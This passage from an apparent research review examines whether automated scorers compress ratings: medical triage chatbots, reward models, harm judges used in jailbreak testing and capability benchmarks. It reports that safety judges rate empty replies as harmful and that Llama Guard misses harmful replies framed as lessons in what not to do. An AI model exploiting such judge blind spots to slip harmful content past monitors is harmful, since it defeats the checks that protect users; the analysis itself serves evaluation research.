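Two other studies also found the largest errors on weak papers, but neither used a second human reference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) covers GPT-5-mini and 1,441 papers, and *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) covers open-weight models whose average ratings were between 7.5 and 9, where the human medians were between 3 and 7. With ratings that high, leniency alone could produce the pattern. A judge that tends to add four points would reach the top of the scale before adding all four to a paper that deserves an 8, so its errors would be smaller on strong papers. The severe essay graders may have had the same problem at the bottom of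 their scale.

*Review Arcade* (2026) reports that language models' ratings now correlate with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlate with each other, but the average gap in points is larger. The models' scale is therefore off, but severity, leniency or compression could each explain this equally well. No study of automated peer review has yet separated compression from the other two and measured its slope.

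### Reward models

There appears to be no direct test of whether reward models compress ratings of quality. Part of the difficulty is that many of them learn by predicting which of two replies people preferred. Their scores have no fixed unit, so there is no slope of 1 to compare them with, and compressing all the scores evenly wouldn't change which reply wins. Uneven compression would matter, because if the scores flatten out near the top, an excellent reply gets almost the same reward in training as a good one.

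*Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, from rewards based on a written list of criteria. The researchers checked how often these rewards picked the same reply from a pair as a judge that they treated as correct. The rewards agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Rewriting the criteria with the help of excellent replies raised the second figure to 49.2%. The lower agreement for the stronger model is consistent with rewards that compress differences between good replies, but we would also expect it if a stronger model's replies are more alike and harder to rank. Agreement on pairs is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

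Other work points to the opposite fault. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that reward models often give different scores to equally good replies. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), researchers scored 10,000 attempts for each combination of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so with enough attempts the highest score can go to a wrong answer. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, can also occur with a scorer that compresses ratings.

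## Do automated risk ratings understate the most dangerous cases?

A scorer can rate a dangerous case too low because it fails to detect the danger (*missed detection*) or because it detects the danger but grades it too mildly (*compressed gravity*). Stretching the scale can correct compressed gravity but not missed detection. Many studies of risk ratings report one error rate that combines the two faults.

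The most direct evidence comes from medical triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. A system *under-triages* a patient when it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs.

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that suggests, among other things, how soon people should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 vignettes, short patient descriptions that clinicians wrote for the study. The vignettes cover 30 situations in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that adds findings such as lab results and vital signs. The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race or sex, mentioned obstacles to getting care, or added a friend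 or relative who played down the symptoms.

Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They accepted two neighboring levels for half of the vignettes and only one level for the rest. On the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health was least accurate at the two ends of the scale. It recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). In 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (64.8%), it recommended care that was too urgent, though never the emergency department. It chose the correct level in 93.0% of semi-urgent responses and 76.9% of urgent ones.

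If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, the tool's ratings averaged 3.48 for emergencies and at least 1.65 for nonurgent cases. From nonurgent cases to emergencies, the average rating therefore rose by at most 0.61 levels for each true level.

ChatGPT Health was less accurate at the ends of the urgency scale than in the middle. It understated 52% of emergencies but at most 23% of urgent cases, and it overstated 65% of nonurgent cases but at most 7% of semi-urgent ones. Ordinary error can't produce this pattern by itself, because on a short scale it makes a judge more accurate at the ends, as in the earlier four-level example. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern central tendency and suggest that the training data may contain too few clinical extremes.

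However, the emergency figure rests on only four vignettes, the ones with "emergency" as the single correct answer. They cover two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the claim that the tool misses half of emergencies depends mostly on one asthma patient. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. The error rate is 17% across all six conditions and 3% without asthma.

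In both that asthma case and the ketoacidosis errors, the tool detected the problem but underrated its severity. One response in the asthma case flagged the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of poor ventilation, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis errors, the tool named the condition but described it as early or mild.

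Compression can't explain the failures of ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which can show a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version with only symptoms and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal lab results. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It was also more reliable for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. A compressed scale would still rank the more dangerous case higher, but the banner sometimes reversed the order.

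Missing information explains much of the error at the nonurgent end. The tool's advice on nonurgent cases was too urgent 95% of the time without test results, compared with 34% when they were included. One patient had a sore throat and a slight fever. When the vignette included a negative strep test, the tool recommended staying home in all 16 responses. Without the test, it recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16, partly to check for strep. That advice seems reasonable, but it counts as an error in the study because the correct level was "monitor at home" in both versions. Missing test results move the tool's ratings toward the middle here, as missing information does for any scorer that gives its best estimate.

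Test results didn't help the tool triage emergencies. It under-triaged them in 18 of 32 responses with test results and 15 of 32 without. All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with lab values, which were only moderately abnormal and which some responses described as reassuring.

### The same emergencies in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the way the models are questioned. The study gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original prompt required an answer of one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. The researchers compared it with three other formats, which varied the wording of the vignette and whether the model answered in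 prose or with a single letter. Two language-model judges then converted the prose answers to the four levels.

The table shows how often the six models recommended the emergency department for each of the four emergency vignettes. For answers in prose, the rate is the average across the two judges.

| Vignette | Original format | Original wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
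|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 100% | 50% | 38% | 100% |
| Asthma, with test results | 100% | 92% | 63% | 100% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 33% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| **Under-triage overall** | **17%** | **35%** | **50%** | **21%** |

In the original format, the six models under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 48 responses, and all 8 errors were on the asthma case without test results. When the models answered a patient's wording in prose, the rate was 50%, close to the 51.6% originally reported for ChatGPT Health. Neither rate is directly comparable to that figure, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four variants they used.

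Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was rated one level below the correct one, at "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the models typically wrote that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to round this advice. They rounded down because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies. In the study, 60% of all prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient would have to check or report. Some of the apparent compression therefore comes from scoring conditional plans on a four-level scale.

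Requiring models to answer with a letter doesn't consistently increase or reduce missed emergencies. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their prose answers. When they had to give a letter, they chose the emergency option in only 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. With the original vignettes, however, models missed fewer emergencies when they answered with a letter than when they answered in prose.

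Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate is a result of how it was measured, a slightly stronger claim than their design supports. They acknowledge that each format elicits a separate answer, so a model may have given different advice in different formats, rather than the same advice scored differently.

The symptoms-only asthma case remains a problem in every format, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 15 of 16 responses. Either all of these systems understate the risk or the label is too high. Three physicians set the label, but another who audited a sample of the answers did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department. Resolving the disagreement would take independent ratings from more physicians, rather than more data from the models.

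### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric emergencies

A larger test found nearly the opposite pattern. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 vignettes, with 28 at each of four levels similar to those in the ChatGPT Health study. Each chatbot received one long message, written as if by the patient or someone close to them, and chose a level. (Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes its own health assistant and paid for the clinician ratings that the study used as a check.)

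The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergency vignettes (5.5%). The rate was 8.1% for vignettes that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies. Across all urgency levels, the chatbots made 786 errors, 763 of which overestimated the urgency.

| Correct level | ChatGPT Health exactly right | Psychiatric chatbots exactly right | Psychiatric chatbots' average rating (1 to 4) |
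|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (home or routine care) | 35.2% | 46.2% | 1.57 |
| 2 (within a week or weeks) | 93.0% | 19.6% | 2.86 |
| 3 (within 24 to 48 hours) | 76.9% | 52.4% | 3.48 |
| 4 (emergency) | 48.4% | 94.4% | 3.94 |

The averages in the last column, calculated from the study's published error sizes, rise by about 0.77 levels for each true level. That is compression by the definition used so far, yet these chatbots hardly ever understate an emergency. They tend to overstate urgency at every level except the top, where no higher rating exists. A compression slope below 1 is therefore not enough to show that a scorer underrates the most dangerous cases, and we also need to know the scorer's severity.

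The vignettes are one likely reason the two studies came out so differently. GPT-5.4 wrote the psychiatric ones to fit a chosen level of urgency, and the prompt for the patient's message required every fact needed to assign that level, so there was little missing information to cause compression. Weilnhammer and colleagues also mention that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, under-triaged 25% of emergency prompts from the ChatGPT Health vignettes when they listed only symptoms and none when they included objective data. The six models in the format study showed the same pattern on asthma when they had to answer with a letter. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that compression varied with the cases in essay grading too.

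When the psychiatric chatbots missed an emergency, they always chose the next level down, though they usually detected that something was badly wrong. Their explanations often mentioned severe deterioration and then cited the absence of a standard warning sign, such as suicidal intent or current violence. This is another example of compressed gravity, much like the case of the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers, so a clinic that reviewed only uncertain answers would not have caught the errors.

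Further analysis suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in where they drew the boundaries between levels. They put the vignettes in a similar order of urgency, but the ones that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate more of the other cases. The researchers then derived a relabeling rule for each chatbot and applied it to newly written messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies, which relabeling could not have achieved if they had been unable to tell the cases apart.

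### High-risk respiratory questions

Most triage studies report a single under-triage rate, which easy cases can lower. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) reported high-risk cases separately in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

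| Chatbot | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions | Acceptable answers, low risk | Acceptable answers, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 92% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 88% | 58% |

All three chatbots did worse on high-risk questions, but part of the difference in under-triage arises because low-risk questions call for routine care or none, which leaves little room to recommend anything less urgent. If all the remaining under-triage occurred on moderate-risk questions, the rates for those questions would be 6%, 12% and 18%. The gap between moderate and high risk could be as small as one or two answers per chatbot, too few to show that the most dangerous cases are under-triaged more often than the next most dangerous.

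The high-risk figures also don't quite add up. The correct answer to every high-risk question was the highest level of urgency, so a chatbot's answer could only match it, fall below it or give no recommendation. For each chatbot, the published figures leave at least two of the 50 answers out of all three categories, so the true under-triage rates could be a few percentage points higher.

This study used five levels of urgency, including the "same day" level that the ChatGPT Health scale lacked. Under-triage on high-risk questions was severe, meaning far too late rather than one level too low, in only 1, 3 and 5 of the 50 answers. In most of the misses, the advice was probably to see a doctor the same day. That could still be dangerous for a patient with a collapsed lung or a severe asthma attack, but it is a much smaller error than advising them to wait two days.

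### Clock drawings and the healthy end of the scale

In the clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest scores indicate the worst impairment, so GPT-5 understated the most severe cases when it raised 0s to 1. It made the same kinds of errors at both ends of the scale on 386 drawings from a separate group in Thailand.

Graded examples only partly fixed the compression. Zhang and colleagues suspected that medical language was making GPT-5 cautious about anything that looked like a diagnosis, so they removed all of it and presented the task as judging image quality. The share of top drawings that received a 5 then fell from 22% to 5%, and the average error rose from 0.67 to 0.82 points, while accuracy on the worst drawings barely changed. Caution about medical verdicts is therefore a poor explanation for the compression.

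The best image model, which the researchers had trained on thousands of these drawings, had an average error of 0.52 points, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 with graded examples. It is more useful to compare how often the models erred toward the middle of the scale, which GPT-5 without examples did on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. Because the trained model learned from these clinicians' own grades, its errors toward the middle are probably due to ambiguous drawings and inconsistent human grades. Only the difference of about eight percentage points suggests a tendency specific to the language model.

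The other language models tended to avoid the top grade, and they also wrongly flagged more good drawings than GPT-5 did under the study's screening cutoff (3 or below). Of the drawings that humans graded 4 or 5, GPT-5 scored 81% above the cutoff, compared with 45% for the newer GPT-5.4, 31% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other models flagged at least 96% of the drawings that humans had graded as impaired, so the main problem with using them for screening would be false alarms among healthy people.

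### Empty replies that rate as dangerous

Researchers also use language models to judge whether another model's output is harmful, for example when they test how easily users can talk that model into breaking its rules. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested these judges by pairing each harmful request with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. The harmless replies included refusals, answers to a different question, replies that repeated the request, and replies that agreed to help and then stopped. A good judge should score all four harmful replies above the other eight.

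Using four published judging prompts, GPT-4o was good at recognizing refusals but bad at recognizing empty replies. With the prompt from JailbreakBench, a set of tests for attacks on model safeguards, it flagged 96% of empty agreements as harmful, contrary to the prompt's instructions. With another prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, it gave an average of 4.7 to replies that merely repeated the request, but only 4.0 to one group of harmful replies that began with a refusal and then complied.

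In one example, a user asks how to steal a neighbor's puppy. A reply that described several methods of theft scored 0.67, while one that promised a step-by-step guide but didn't provide it scored 1. The judging prompt asks GPT-4o only for a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the researchers averaged three runs, so 0.67 means that it flagged the harmful reply in two of them. The score is therefore the share of runs in which GPT-4o judged the reply unsafe, though it can be mistaken for a rating of severity.

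These errors are not compression, because the judge ranks harmless replies above harmful ones. It apparently responds more to signs of cooperation than to usable content, so stretching its scale would only push the harmless replies further up. Some specialized classifiers instead missed harmful replies. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, gave an average score of 0.08 out of 1 to harmful replies that presented their content as a lesson in what not to do.

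A decades-old measure of word overlap called ROUGE did better than every language-model judge in the test, scoring 0.82 out of 1 when the best GPT-4o prompt scored 0.75. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because ROUGE needs someone to supply a known harmful answer to compare with the reply. The winning version measures how many of that answer's words also appear in the reply, so a one-line reply can't score well whatever it says. Newer models than GPT-4o may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat a high harm score as a measure of danger.

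### Graded harm ratings against human ratings

Very few studies check how judges grade the most harmful material, even when the judges use a graded scale. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rates the harm done by AI counselors from 1 to 5. Two experts reviewed 100 of the dialogues but only labeled each one as harmful or not. The judge gave a 2 or higher to between 91.5% and 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful. A judge that never rated a harmful dialogue above 2 could have done just as well on this test.

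*Chain of Risk* (2026) offers some evidence against compression. On a sample of 80 examples, language-model judges and people gave exactly the same 1-to-5 severity grade 84.7% of the time for a model's reasoning and 86.7% of the time for its final answers. Pairs of people agreed slightly less often. However, these figures combine all five grades. The judges score every example on twenty separate safety principles, and most examples probably violate only a few, so much of the agreement may be on grades of 1. The high overall agreement therefore doesn't show whether judges underrate the most severe cases.

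Another approach is to check how closely models agree with people on the most extreme topics. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares language models with people on 5,990 online comments, and their overall hate-speech scores correlated at 0.92. On individual questions, agreement between the models and the typical human answer was 0.87 for violence and 0.79 for genocide (where 1 is perfect). Genocide was also the only one of the ten questions on which the models agreed with one another less than people did. Models may struggle with the gravest content, or agreement may be lower because few comments mention genocide, since this kind of statistic tends to fall when almost every answer is the same. The figures don't show whether the models rated such comments too low.

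Disagreements between models and people can also depend more on the subject than on the degree of harm. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful 23 models and 247 people in Britain rated various stereotypes. The ratings correlated at 0.62, but the models underrated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income relative to people, and overrated those about gender. The paper notes that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training. A judge with this pattern would understate some of the worst cases and overstate others, and no single adjustment to its scale would fix both.

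Disagreement among experts can also make a judge look biased. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which rates replies to people in mental-health crises, compares how often a judge scores above or below an expert with how often one expert scores above or below another. It attributes its judges' lopsided errors to disagreement among the experts. Few studies of harm make this comparison, which is much like the placebo test for essay graders.

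*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring how far AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, comes closest to a direct test of ratings for the most dangerous cases. Its automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gives two scores out of 100. One measures how well a model resisted a persistent user, where a high score means safe behavior, and the other measures how usable a harmful answer would be, where a high score means danger. Three specialists scored 50 dialogues and 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores.

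The judge scored the dialogues an average of 23.8 points higher than the specialists did, and the answers 18.4 points higher. Because the scales run in opposite directions, this means it rated the dialogues as safer than the specialists did and the answers as more dangerous. The gap was widest for the dialogues the specialists considered most dangerous, but for the answers it narrowed as the harm increased.

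One fault could produce both of the failures that Jin and colleagues describe as running in opposite directions. If a judge adds points to every score and also compresses the range of scores, it will be least accurate at the low end of the scale and most accurate at the high end. On the dialogue scale, low numbers indicate danger. Whether compression hides the most dangerous cases can therefore depend on the designers' arbitrary choice of which end of the scale to label 100.

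Errors in the specialists' scores might exaggerate this pattern, as luck in sale prices does for property tax. But the gap also widened when the researchers sorted the dialogues by the judge's own verdict, which those errors don't affect. It was 17 points for the 31 dialogues the judge rated safe, 31 points for the 11 it rated borderline and 40 points for the 8 it rated unsafe. If the judge only scored too high overall, and compressed its scores no more than its limited information required, the gap would be about the same in each group. This is some of the best evidence that a risk judge can understate the worst cases by more than missing information explains. However, the unsafe group has only eight dialogues, and the scale's upper limit may contribute to the pattern, because a judge that already gives safe dialogues close to 100 can't overrate them by 40 points.

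Jin and colleagues also used the specialists' scores to recalibrate the ratings of harmful answers from 12 commercial models. The models' averages ranged from 69 to 78 before the adjustment and from about 52 to 56 after it. The adjustment brought the scores closer to what the specialists would have given, but it also shrank the gap between the most and least dangerous models by almost half.

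## Do capability tests understate the strongest AI systems?

A capability test is also a scorer that grades a whole AI system, usually by the share of questions it answers correctly. If the test compresses differences in ability, the strongest system looks closer to its rivals than it is. OpenAI says such results inform its decisions about safety and release, so an error in the strongest system's score could matter a good deal.

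The compression is harder to measure directly for AI systems than for houses or patients. A house eventually sells and a patient may get a scan, but nobody has an independent measurement of an AI system's capability. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the parts of a test that could understate the strongest systems: the answer key, the grader, and the statistics that turn answers into an estimate of ability. Researchers have found faulty answer keys that lowered a top system's score. The argument that weak graders and statistical shrinkage also understate top systems relies mainly on derivation, and one well-known measure of ability seems to err in the opposite direction.

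### Wrong answer keys

Suppose mistakes in an answer key cause 6% of correct answers to be marked wrong, and two systems have true accuracies of 98% and 90%.

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger system's accuracy | 98% | 92.1% |
| Weaker system's accuracy | 90% | 84.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8 | 7.5 |
| Weaker system's error rate, relative to the stronger one's | 5 times | 2 times |
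| Gap in log-odds | 1.70 | 0.76 |

The gap between the two systems barely changes in percentage points. But the weaker system actually makes five times as many mistakes as the stronger one, and on this test it appears to make only twice as many. This kind of difference shows up in the *log-odds* of a score, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, and the gap in log-odds shrinks by more than half. For two systems in the middle of the range, with true accuracies of 60% and 40%, the same key would shrink that gap by only 6%.

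More generally, if a key rejects a share $\epsilon$ of correct answers and accepts a share $\delta$ of incorrect ones, a system with true accuracy $p$ scores

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \delta\,(1-p)$$

The compression slope is $1 - \epsilon - \delta$, or 0.94 in the example. How severe this is depends on whether people compare accuracies or error rates, and error rates are usually more informative for systems near the top.

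In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), errors in answer keys written by leading physicists initially lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The study gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed them, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

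Errors like these cost the best system the most. With web access, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, while the weakest agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21. A wrong key to a problem that Astra could solve therefore always took a point from Astra, but it took one from GLM less than half the time. (A review that starts from answers marked wrong can only raise a score, so one might suspect that 49 is generous. But the answers were mostly numbers that an agent is unlikely to match by accident.)

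Chandra and colleagues also note that pass rates on their problems are higher than on some other physics benchmarks, even though their problems seem more advanced to them. They mention recent work suggesting that some of those benchmarks have inaccurate grading. If so, the best systems may be better at physics than those benchmarks indicate, but nobody has shown that inaccurate grading explains the difference in pass rates.

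### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and the change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution with any other name failed.

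That comes to about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown. Under the same assumption, the score on the other 418 problems would have risen from 90% to 97%, and the failure rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

But GPT-5.2 solved, apparently from memory, 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. If a model scored 80.9% and 31 of its successes came from flawed problems, it solved only about 89% of the sound ones, not 97%. The audit proves that the tests rejected good work, but it doesn't measure how far the final scores understated the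 best models.

It also looked only at problems that a model tended to fail, so it was bound to find overly strict tests and miss overly lax ones. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, well above the roughly 70% that would be possible if no model could pass a broken task. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

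Some tests were flawed in the model's favor. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem. Lax tests also narrow the gap between systems, but by raising weak systems' scores more than strong ones', because weak systems submit more incomplete fixes. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

It is well established that some answer keys contain errors, and correcting them in the physics test raised the top score. How much these errors compress scores is still only estimated by arithmetic. Measuring it would require publishing every system's score under both the old key and the corrected one.

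### Graders weaker than the system they grade

Open-ended work such as a research proposal has no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge it. A judge that knows less than the system it is grading tends to make its mistakes on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that separate the strongest systems from the rest.

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, two systems both do the 80 routine ones correctly. On the 20 hard ones, the stronger system succeeds 18 times and the weaker one 8 times, so their true scores are 98 and 88. The grader is always right about the routine tasks but guesses on the hard ones, passing half of each system's answers. Both systems then score 90. The grader judges 90% of the answers correctly, but the ten-point gap between the systems disappears. If it made the same number of errors at random across all 100 tasks, the gap would be eight points.

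*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts, and it shows how poorly some judges tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound but identified only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With this judge, a research system would score 100% if all its proposals were sound and 94.6% if none were, which is a compression slope of about 0.05.

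A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals that the model caught to 55.6% and changed the slope to 0.30, although the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. Much of the original compression therefore came from how the researchers asked the question, as it did for some of the judges of job performance, rather than from limits on what the model could detect. The original result doesn't establish that current models judge this badly.

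To show that a grader's limited ability narrows the measured gap between the strongest systems, researchers would need to have increasingly capable judges grade the same set of work, of known quality, from systems of different strengths. If the theory is right, the gap should widen as the judges improve. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest is *Chasing the Tail*, which studied rewards for replies from a weaker and a stronger model, but it varied only the system being graded, not the grader's ability.

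Test designers can avoid much of the problem by giving the grader less to do. Chandra and colleagues had their agents convert every formula to a number so that grading didn't require a model's judgment. A grader that only compares an answer with a reference doesn't have to be able to solve the test question, but its verdicts are only as good as the reference answer.

### Estimates of ability that shrink toward the average

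Many tests don't report a simple percentage. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, infers the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, someone with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates people above that level from people below it. To find how well a given ability fits someone's answers, we multiply together $P_j$ for every question they got right and $1 - P_j$ for every question they got wrong. The product is the likelihood, $L(\theta)$.

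Choosing the ability with the highest likelihood works for most people but breaks down for anyone with a perfect score, because a higher ability always fits better and the estimate goes to infinity. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by adding a prior, $f(\theta)$, which describes how ability is distributed in the population. The usual estimate is the average ability after combining the two:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\int \theta\, L(\theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int L(\theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

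Bayesian estimation is the best-estimate scorer from the start of the report, and it compresses scores for the same reason. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* applies maximum-likelihood and Bayesian estimation to 1,500 students' answers to 31 mathematics questions from a Colorado state test. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 1.16, even without the infinite ones, while the Bayesian estimates had a standard deviation of 0.92. Since the model sets the standard deviation of true ability at 1, the compression slope is about $0.92^2$, or 0.84.

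The pull toward the average is stronger for top students. The Bayesian estimate keeps roughly a share $I/(I+1)$ of a student's distance from the average, where $I$ is the amount of information the test provides at that level of ability. With the question difficulties Briggs lists, $I$ is about 6.7 for an average student but only 2.3 for a student two standard deviations above average, because few of the questions are hard enough to challenge that student. The share kept therefore falls from about 87% to about 70%. The same applies to an AI system that can easily answer nearly every question.

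The Bayesian estimate can still be a good one. Chang, Porcino and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, found that a regularized Bayesian method predicted better than the standard alternative on a disability questionnaire. For AI systems, the important questions are whether the published measures of ability use a prior of this kind and how strong it is.

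### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for $P_j$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models, or about seven scores per model. The fit minimizes squared error plus an L2 penalty, which pulls estimates toward zero much as a bell-shaped prior centered there would.

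The penalty has the most influence on models whose scores carry little information. Near the top of the S-curve, a large difference in capability changes the score very little. Under least squares, a score of 97% carries only about a seventieth as much information about a model's capability as a score of 50%. The penalty could therefore noticeably lower the estimated capability of a model that scored near the maximum on every benchmark it took. This is only a derivation, though, and the effect on the published index could be negligible.

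Faulty answer keys make the understatement worse. The curve goes up to 100%, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark could keep even a perfect model from reaching that score. If the real limit is 94%, the method counts the missing 6% as a lack of capability, and because it works on a log-odds scale, its estimates are compressed about as much as the first table shows.

Continuing to add harder benchmarks to the index is a good defense against both problems. Epoch AI says that the index has no maximum and that benchmark scores near 0% or 100% are poor at showing which model is more capable. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general score. For scores in a single domain, such as mathematics, Epoch also requires at least two results between 5% and 95%. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks,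 on which few models do well. This would tend to overstate the ability of the models that succeed, at least at first.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in hours. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people need for it, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) gives the probability that a model succeeds on a task of length $t$ as

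$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ for each model separately, so nothing draws a strong model's estimate toward the average model's.

Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on $\beta$, which METR describes as a mistake. The penalty made the curves too shallow. Strong models pass most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length for them, so their time horizons were too long. Weak models tended to get horizons that were too short. A prior on ability would have had the opposite effect, drawing the models together. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

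Failures on easy tasks still make the curves too shallow. When METR altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

Errors in the task lengths also make the strongest models look better than they are. METR times people on most tasks and estimates the rest, and it calculates that 80% of timings are within a factor of three of the true length. Because of regression toward the mean, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to be shorter than recorded, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

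The direction changes at a higher standard of reliability. In METR's analysis, recent models' 80% horizons (the task length at which they succeed four times in five) appear too low, and some alternative curves would as much as double them. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using a Bayesian version of item response theory, argues that the 80% horizons overstate ability about tenfold because METR doesn't allow for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Given such a large disagreement, the 80% figures are a poor basis for a claim about compression.

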